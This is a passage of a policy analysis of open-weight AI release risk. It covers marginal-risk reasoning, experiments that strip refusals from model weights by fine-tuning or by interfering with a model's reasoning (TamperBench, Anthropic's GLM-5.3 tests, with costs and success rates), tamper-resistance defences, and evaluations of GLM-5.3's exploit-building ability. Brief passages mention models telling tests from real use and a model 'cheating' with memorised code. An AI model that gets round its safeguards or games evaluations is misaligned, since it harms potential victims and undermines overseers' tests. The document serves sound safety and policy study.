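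They also argue that American liability law may reward companies for releasing weights, the component they can least control, and discourage them from releasing the records that would most help outsiders hold them to account. A developer that publishes weights "as is" can argue that it gave up control over later use and so did not cause the harm, but one that publishes its system prompts, logs or internal safety tests gives future plaintiffs evidence of negligence. Courts have yet to settle much of this, so the argument is more a prediction about incentives than a description of how companies behave.

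Nobel and colleagues give reasons for and against opening each component but do not provide a way to rank components for a particular misuse. They also stress that the effect of opening one component depends on how open the others are.

### Necessary, sufficient or easy to replace

To rank components by risk, it helps to ask whether the misuse would fail without the component, whether the component is enough by itself, and whether an attacker could easily get a substitute. A component adds most to the risk when the misuse depends on it, attackers already have everything else they need, and no substitute would work.

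The table applies these questions to the case of a criminal group that wants to run a model on its own machines, without safeguards or monitoring, to write malicious software.

| Component | Necessary? | Sufficient alone? | Easy to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No, the group also needs software, hardware and skill | Only if an equally capable open-weight model exists |
| Inference code | Yes | No | Usually, because general-purpose software runs most published models |
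| Training code | No | No | Yes, for fine-tuning |
| Training data | No | No, turning data into a model takes a costly training run | Partly, because large public collections of web text exist |
| Documentation | No | No | Often, from research papers and other users |
| Permissive licence | No, criminals can ignore the terms | No | Not needed |

Weights matter most to risk, but how much they add depends on whether an equally capable open-weight model is already available. The first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability may carry nearly all of the added risk. If a second developer publishes an equally capable model a month later, criminals gain almost nothing from it.

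Code and data together can substitute for weights, but only after a training run like Olmo 3's. An attacker who could download the finished model would have little reason to do this, so releasing the code and general training text adds little for them once the weights are public. But a specialised dataset, such as a carefully assembled collection of hazardous biology, might be hard to replace and could be used to give other models an ability they lack.

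Which component carries the most risk depends on the misuse. If the harm is the exposure of medical records, the data are necessary and sufficient, and the weights are usually a much less direct source. Someone trying to get requests past a company's hosted filter would benefit from a description of that filter and does not need the model's weights. Making sexual images of real people does require weights, but older image models are already widely available, so one more release of similar quality changes little. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in this case, but they compared open models as a group with a world that had none, so both judgements can be right.

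### When small increases add up

A developer deciding whether to publish usually makes the narrower comparison, between its own model and those already available. That baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the risk of some attack by 5% over the previous level. Together they raise it by about 63% (1.05^10 − 1). A rule that allows any release adding less than 10% to the current risk would allow all ten. If the rule measured the increase from the original level instead, the second release would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 10.25%.

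Defences can cancel this out. If defenders also cut the risk by 5% after each release, it ends about 2.5% lower than it began. The figures are invented, and real releases will not come in equal steps, but they show how much the result depends on new defences, the fifth step of the method. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one will miss both the accumulated risk and the defences developed in response.

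Timing creates a similar problem. If two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its release will add no risk, because the other model will be available anyway. The risk goes up when both publish, but by this measure neither company raised it.

The marginal standard is still the right one for a company that wants to know what its own decision will change. A government that can set rules for every company should also ask what would happen if they all published, and compare that with conditions on a fixed date. Such a baseline is hard to agree on, but Zhang warns that comparisons can mislead without one.

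### Staged release

Thinking Machines, the AI company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, accepts part of this criticism. After testing, it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, but it calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its accessibility or its ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use.

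Those extra considerations are part of marginal risk, properly calculated, because they affect how many people could succeed in doing harm. The company goes beyond marginal risk when it asks whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and whether defenders have AI tools of their own. Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but wider access also reaches more attackers. The company therefore proposes staged release, with options such as access for vetted defenders, a monitored API and hosted fine-tuning before the weights become public. At each stage the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

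Releasing in stages is better than making a single decision on release day, mainly because every stage before the last is reversible. It also gives defenders a head start. But the company sets no threshold for moving from one stage to the next and says that it has not mapped the whole path. Its conclusion about Inkling still used existing open-weight models as the baseline, so ten companies could each follow the same reasoning and together produce the 63% increase. The early stages also provide limited evidence about the last one, because requests to a monitored service reveal little about what an attacker would do in private with the safeguards removed. A rival can defeat the plan by publishing a comparable model first.

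### Who gains from weights

The harm a release adds also depends on who can use it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops such models and so has an interest in the answer. Tse and colleagues add, however, that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others. The recipients don't need the skill to alter the model, though they still need hardware or somebody to run it for them.

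Suppose 10 skilled groups and 1,000 unskilled people want to carry out the same attack. A new model raises each group's chance of success from 20% to 22%, and each unskilled person's from 0.1% to 0.5%. On average, this adds 0.2 successful attacks by the skilled groups and 4 by the unskilled people, who therefore cause nearly all the added harm. If the model is so large that only 10 of the unskilled people can run it, they add 0.04 successful attacks, and the skilled groups become the main concern. But if someone then offers an altered copy as a cheap online service, the other 990 can use it too, and most of the added harm again comes from unskilled people.

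A test that measures only how much a model helps experts would miss most of the danger in the first and last situations. Tse and colleagues therefore assess the model's abilities together with the source of the threat, the setting where people use the model and society's capacity to cope. They also want developers of open-weight models to act at lower levels of dangerous ability, because monitoring and account closures can't make up for a mistake after release.

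Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers a more detailed way to describe attackers, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker may be strong in some of these and weak in others. A model that explains laboratory work, for example, might greatly help a wealthy group with no biologists but add very little for a trained biologist with no laboratory. According to Zhang, developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or change them from one evaluation to the next, which makes their results hard to compare.

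Zhang's scheme provides no way to count the attackers of each kind, and any estimate of total harm needs that count. The scheme would still improve testing. Zhang wants developers to specify which kinds of attacker they are considering before they run an evaluation, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. This would prevent a company from waiting for the results and then choosing the kind of attacker that its model helps least.

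## Experiments on whether built-in safeguards survive once weights are public

Built-in safeguards are the only ones that remain with a model's weights after publication, so their value then depends on how hard they are to remove. Some evaluators test this by sending harmful requests to the published model, with or without misleading prompts. Others first alter the weights, as an attacker could, and then send the requests. Published models sometimes resist prompts fairly well, but none of the models described below kept refusing when a determined tester could change the weights.

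### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training comes after pretraining and uses far fewer examples. It trains the model to decline certain requests but does not erase what the model has already learned. A model that declines to write malicious software retains its programming ability and its knowledge of how software fails. An attacker therefore only has to change how the model responds to a request, without teaching it the subject. A small change to the weights can be enough, and it leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

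*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings from 2023 and 2024 that support this account. Researchers found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could suppress a model's refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken them. Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern of numbers that largely determined whether the model refused. If so little of the model controls refusal, someone can remove the refusals without disturbing much else.

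A company that uses harmless data to adapt an open-weight model to answer customers' questions may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Tse and colleagues class this as an accident risk because the developer's original safety tests may no longer apply to the adapted model.

### GLM-5.2 as its developer released it

In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights and ran them unaltered on rented servers, using only prompts to try to get round the safeguards (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

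CAISI sent 30 requests for help with hacking to GLM-5.2, each with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, with no malicious purpose stated. Its refusals seem to have depended more on whether a request sounded malicious than on what the work could be used to do. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

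CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights. That is the right comparison for predicting which model a criminal would find easier to misuse, but it does not show that the American companies train better refusals, because their filters may account for the difference.

CAISI tested no version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The results still matter for people who run the model as released. GLM-5.2 withstood all the public attacks that hide instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to take control of an AI agent. The person who controls the weights benefits from that resistance and has no reason to remove it, unlike refusals, which restrict what that person can do with the model.

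### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced the next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company thought the model so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. During that time, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

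Anthropic published its own tests of the released model on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk (2026) gives the breakdown in *Open weights, no brakes*, with 50 attempts for each variant.

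| Technique | Access needed | GLM-5.3 complied | Hosted Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompt | Ability to send requests | 64% | Refused |
| Interference with the model's reasoning | Control over how the model runs | 92% | Anthropic's API does not allow it |
| Refusals removed from the weights | The weights | 100% | Outsiders do not have the weights |

Removing the refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Training the much smaller Olmo 3 model from scratch cost more than 600 times what Anthropic spent.

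The model Anthropic altered complied in every simulated attack. In separate tests of clearly harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, depending on the test. It did as well on science questions as before, which one would expect if refusal training leaves knowledge in place.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to models it hosts, so these findings serve its interests. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, thinks the company's concern could be both genuine and convenient. He also notes that Anthropic did not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. Outsiders can check the GLM-5.3 results by repeating the tests on the same public weights, but they cannot do this for Claude because they can reach it only through Anthropic's service.

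The tests have two other limits. With only 50 attempts, the 64% figure could be off by more than 10 percentage points, though even 50% would be a poor result for a safeguard. The attacks were also simulated, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. GLM-5.3 may have complied more readily because the scenario looked artificial. That would not explain why refusals fell after Anthropic altered the weights, since the refusal rate was over 90% before the change.

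The comparison with Claude is limited because Anthropic could try only the misleading prompt on it. The tests show that hosting blocks the other two techniques, but not that Claude's refusals would survive if its weights leaked. Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" is also overstated. Z.ai had trained refusals into the model, and it often refused clearly harmful requests before anyone altered it, though those refusals did not last once others had the weights.

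### Tests on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues provide broader evidence than one company's tests of one model, which might reflect an unusually weak release. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with up to about 8 billion weights. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The testers assumed that the attacker had full access to the weights and could observe and change the model's internal activity.

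The researchers used nine forms of tampering, some imitating a well-meaning business and others a deliberate attacker. For each model and form of tampering, they tried 40 versions and kept the most damaging one. This search matters because a poorly chosen attack can make a defence look effective.

The researchers scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. This harm score is not a refusal rate, since a model that complies but gives a vague answer scores low. They also required each altered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In symbols, they looked for:

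Worst-case harm = the highest *h*(*a*) over all attacks *a* for which *u*(*a*) ≥ 0.9 × *u*(0)

Here *h*(*a*) is the harm score after attack *a*, *u*(*a*) is the knowledge score after it, and *u*(0) is the original model's knowledge score. Without the condition, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers. One Qwen model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximised the harm score alone.

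All 21 models reached a worst-case harm score above 0.74 while keeping their abilities within the 10% limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Their scores before tampering varied, and one Mistral model started at 0.64, so attackers had less to remove from it. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than malicious attacks. On the undefended Llama model, it led to an average harm score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the attacks.

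In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no safer. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller version. Hossain and colleagues call these trials preliminary, and the models are still much smaller than GLM-5.3. Together with Anthropic's result, however, the results make it unlikely that size alone will protect a model's refusals.

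### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against this kind of tampering. For an open-weight model, a defence has to be in the weights before release. One approach, tamper-resistant training, has the developer practise against simulated attackers:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker might.
2. It measures how harmful the copy has become.
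3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary tasks, so that the model stays useful, and then repeats the process with other simulated attacks.

Put schematically, the developer looks for weights *w* that minimise:

ordinary error(*w*) + λ × harm(*A*(*w*))

*A*(*w*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and λ sets how much the developer values resistance relative to ordinary performance. A high λ may produce a model that is hard to misuse partly because it performs poorly on all tasks. The method also has to work against attacks that the developer never simulated, since a real attacker may use one.

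Other defences disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful material. Still others are designed to make the model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm, so that it becomes useless to the attacker.

According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers introducing these defences often claimed they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers attacked the defended models, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Casper also worked on *TamperBench*, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

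*A Few Steps Further* (2026) recounts how Qi and colleagues re-tested two well-known defences, one of them a tamper-resistant training method called TAR. They overturned the original conclusions by repeating the attacks from different random starting points or modestly changing the training set-up. The original experiments had measured resistance to a few particular attacks, and that resistance did not carry over to close variants.

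*A Few Steps Further* extends the re-testing to six defences. It examines whether a defence that has no such faults, and does stop the attack its inventors tried, still holds if the attacker keeps training. The study finds that the defences erode. According to the study, an attacker with the weights can continue past the point where a researcher would end the test, for as long as the money lasts, and few realistic attackers could afford 100 attempts but not 1,000.

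Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness, as well as a large loss of ability. When they attacked a Llama model that TAR's own developers had defended, the worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Eight percentage points of the difference came from not following the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. A business would be unlikely to accept such a large loss of ability for a modest gain in resistance.

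The researchers then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models for which the researchers reported that comparison. Two others reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores from around 40% to below 10%, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

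The most encouraging results came from a weaker attack that used less training and mostly harmless data. The researchers also tuned the defences against this attack before testing them. The table shows the harm scores for TAR and for Booster, another defence that developers add before release.

| Defence and model | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, tuned defence | Full-strength attack, tuned defence |
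|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster on Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR on Llama 3 8B (post-trained) | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

Booster nearly eliminated the harm from the weak attack on one model but helped much less on another. Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases, so better versions of these methods may be possible. However, none of the methods stopped the full-strength attack, and someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to use the weak one instead.

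A defence could still be useful if it only made removal more expensive. If it raised Anthropic's $1,200 estimate tenfold, the $12,000 cost would deter many individuals, but not an organised criminal group, which could then share the altered model. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make a model refuse. With data filtering, the model never learns the hazardous material, so an attacker would have to teach it to the model.

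### Closed models and hosted fine-tuning

A company that hosts its model can back up shallow refusals with external safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Closed developers sometimes offer less restricted versions of their models too. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos is a version of its Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. Z.ai made a similar choice during its two-week delay, but gave up that control when it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

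Hosted fine-tuning makes closed models more like open ones, because customers can change how the model behaves. But the company can screen the examples that customers upload, add safety training during fine-tuning, and repair the model's refusals afterwards. A publisher of weights can't require anyone to do these things.

These extra defences have not solved the problem. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which fine-tuning on data that could pass a company's screening made models behave harmfully. Davies and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, argue that defences that judge each item separately are fundamentally limited. The refusals in a closed model can therefore be as shallow as those in an open one, and a company that sells fine-tuning gives customers a way to weaken them.

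However, the consequences are easier to contain because the altered model stays on the company's servers, behind its filters. *TamperBench* does not measure how much protection this provides, because the researchers ran their attacks as someone with the weights would, with no screening to evade.

Their results for the weak attack may matter more to hosting companies than to publishers of weights. A hosting company can limit how long customers train a model and reject most of the harmful examples they upload. That would limit an attacker to something like the weak attack, against which a defence such as Booster might add useful protection. This is an inference from experiments on small open-weight models, and the table's uneven results suggest that a company would have to check whether the defence works on its own model.

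### What removal requires besides the weights

The experiments suggest that a developer that publishes weights gains little protection by withholding its training code, data or documentation. Hossain and colleagues attacked Mistral and Qwen models without knowing the details of their safety training, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights were about as vulnerable as Llama models of that size.

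Withholding a model's base weights also seems to be an ineffective safeguard. A developer might publish only the post-trained version, hoping that refusals will be harder to remove without the version from before refusal training, but the differences between the two versions after attacks were too small for this to be effective. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were slightly less harmful than base models after attacks. For the version with 4 billion weights, the worst-case scores were 0.85 for the post-trained model and 0.89 for the base model. The Llama 3 models showed the reverse pattern, apparently because the post-trained versions gave better answers once they complied.

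Some developers want models to label their output as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues warn that people with access to a model's weights can also remove or bypass any such labelling built into it. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai helped write their framework.

Hardware is the main remaining obstacle for the largest models, since running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 still requires data-centre equipment. Skill matters less once someone shares an altered copy, and Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of the model's release.

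Developers should therefore plan for people using their open-weight models without refusals. Hossain and colleagues point out that evaluators often test only the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they will be after release. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

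## Tests of what openly released models can do in harmful hands

Most evidence about what openly released models can do for an attacker concerns hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack works by running it. Help with biological weapons is harder to measure because a person has to do the laboratory work.

### Worst-case tests before release

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case for its misuse. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on practice hacking contests. They then compared the fine-tuned models with open and closed ones on tests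 of dangerous abilities.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" danger threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available to the public but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

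The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI trained gpt-oss about as well as any attacker could. That was plausible in 2025, when few attackers could match the company's staff or computing power. But the weights will remain available as training methods improve, so the comparison will become less reassuring over time. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, although publishing the weights let others repeat the experiment.

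The comparison with open models depended on what rivals had already published. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index of ability. The larger gpt-oss model scores 141 on this index, and o3 scores 147. A Qwen model that Alibaba had published 11 days before gpt-oss came out scores 146. These scores are uncertain by several points, but they fit OpenAI's account. An attacker in August 2025 could already download a model that was probably at least as capable as gpt-oss.

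Thinking Machines ran a wider set of tests on Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its internal evaluations had three parts:

- dangerous knowledge about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings;
- harmful requests of many kinds, including some that had the models use other software;
- harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

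In each part, both models scored in line with other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. The company also fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done.

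The outside tests covered harms that OpenAI's study left out, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, which can happen without an attacker. The fine-tuning study matters more for deliberate misuse. The company drew on all three kinds of test to conclude that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

### Five evaluations of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, and five outside organisations reported on its hacking ability within about two months. CAISI released its assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's on 29 September. The security firm Irregular followed in October, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). On 30 October, Epoch AI published an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Japan's AI Safety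 Institute published its results the same day, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Some of the comparisons below come from *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Attack 41 known flaws in a browser component, best of three tries | About 9.8 of 16 points | About four months behind leading US models |
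| Japan's AI Safety Institute | The same 41 flaws, one try each | 8.34 of 16 points | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
| Anthropic | Build working attacks on software flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different version of the test |
| Epoch AI | Attack current browsers, using published security fixes | All six Firefox releases, but not Chrome | None |

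CAISI and the Japanese institute both used a test called ExploitBench. Its 41 tasks concern past flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome and some other browsers. The model submits an attack, and the test runs it and scores it out of 16 for how much control it gains. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels on eight tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679. The institute warns that V8 ran without the protections that surround it in a real browser, so even a full score does not amount to breaking into someone's computer.

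Irregular based its scenarios on real incidents. GLM-5.3 had to choose a route through a network, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them, and the model refused none of the tasks. In the three scenarios it completed, it started from a foothold in one application, worked across several machines and extracted the target data. Irregular counted a scenario as completed if the model finished it even once, so the results show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they would succeed.

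Epoch's experiment is the closest of the five to a real attack, because its targets were current versions of browsers that millions of people use. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can learn about a flaw that most people's software still has. To imitate an unsophisticated attacker, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out and up to 48 hours to work. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, an attacker could have stolen files from a person who merely visited a web page.

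Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after the preparation is done. A real attacker could skip some of that preparation but probably not all of it. The attacks on the latest versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

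### Why the results differ

Anthropic's results suggest that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the best closed models, while Irregular's suggest that it was far behind. Much of the disagreement arises because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which dates from April, and Irregular compared it with the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's index of hacking ability puts GLM-5.3 at 160 points, Mythos Preview at 165 and GPT-6 Astra at 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

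Anthropic's results don't establish which of the two models succeeds more often. GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in about 14%. If all the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six successes in 410. Repeated attempts on the same flaws would make the comparison even less certain.

The choice of task affects the results just as much. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which requires turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that the open model had matched Mythos 5. Irregular's scenarios are harder still, because one failed step can end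 the whole attack.

Testers also allow different numbers of tries. Z.ai's 54.4% is equivalent to 8.7 points, close to the Japanese result, while CAISI got about 9.8 by keeping the best of three tries for each task. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in three is:

1 − (1 − *p*)³

If *p* is 20%, that chance is about 49%. Counting the best try makes sense for an attacker who can practise offline, where a failure wastes only computing time. The success rate on a single try is a better guide to attacks on a live network, where a failure may alert the defenders.

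In its first round of tests, Japan's AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 points, well below the older GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. Staff changed three settings in the test software and ran both models again. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, although its weights had not changed. The institute does not know how much each setting contributed. According to 日本時事新聞, it now cautions that failing under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because people with the weights can keep changing the conditions.

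That caution applies to Epoch's failed attempt against Chrome, which also cost about $100,000. The researchers say the result isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe from more advanced prompts or better models. They thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish in November, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at such work.

Memory can instead raise scores. Irregular ran separate tests in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The ExploitBench flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen descriptions of them or even finished attacks. Epoch's test largely avoids this problem because the Firefox versions came out after the model did, so it could not have memorised the fixes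 and had to work from them during the test.

Together, the five evaluations are good evidence that GLM-5.3 can build serious attacks with little human help, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a defended target. UK, Japanese and American evaluators have mostly tested the model on simulated networks or isolated software, where nobody was trying to detect and stop it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

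Capability lag puts results like these on a timescale. An analyst scores many models on a common scale, takes the best open-weight score and finds out when a closed model first reached it:

Lag on a given day = that day − the day a closed model first matched the best open-weight score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones on an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. The lag at launch was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

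The best open-weight model's lag behind the frontier grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If a new best open-weight model appears every *R* days and trails the frontier by *L* days at launch, the average lag is *L* + *R*/2. With a launch lag of 64 days and a new best model every 60 days, the average would be 94 days. Lags measured at launch therefore understate how far open models usually trail the frontier.

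Epoch AI's estimates for general ability are similar. It first put open models' average lag at three months, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. The recent gap is about 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag on hacking appears to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The underlying index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build attacks. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores are based on only a few of these tests.

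CAISI estimated a lag of only about four months for the same model, but the two estimates may be closer than they seem because they may count to different dates. GLM-5.3 scored between GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. The lag is between six and seven and a half months if counted from those dates to Epoch's October newsletter, and between four and six if counted to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with a model from February, so it probably compared release dates for GLM-5.3 too.

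Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on the earlier GLM-5.2. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, in a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

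Open models may be further behind on long attacks than on separate skills, and Irregular's results fit that pattern. AISI has fewer network scenarios, so it treats the network test as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and the Japanese tests show how much such effort can matter. All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with private models, so the lag behind the most capable models in existence is probably longer.

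### What the lag gives defenders

A lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic tried to use that time with its limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that vetted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

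A discovered flaw remains dangerous until users have installed a fix. Epoch's experiment shows that attackers can exploit the delay before installation, because every published fix reveals a weakness in software that people are still running. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built an attack in less than two days. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Without such changes, a successful search for flaws could temporarily give attackers more flaws to exploit.

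Security teams already rank software flaws by severity and by whether criminals are exploiting them. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes that they also consider which flaws an open-weight model has managed to exploit in tests, and whether their own organisation runs the affected software. It hasn't tested whether this would improve their decisions, and it warns against postponing a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

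The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and a single release could shorten it again, so nobody can plan on a fixed number of months. The averages also don't show how defenders differ. A large software company with early access to a closed model might use the whole period, while a small hospital without that access has to wait for its suppliers.

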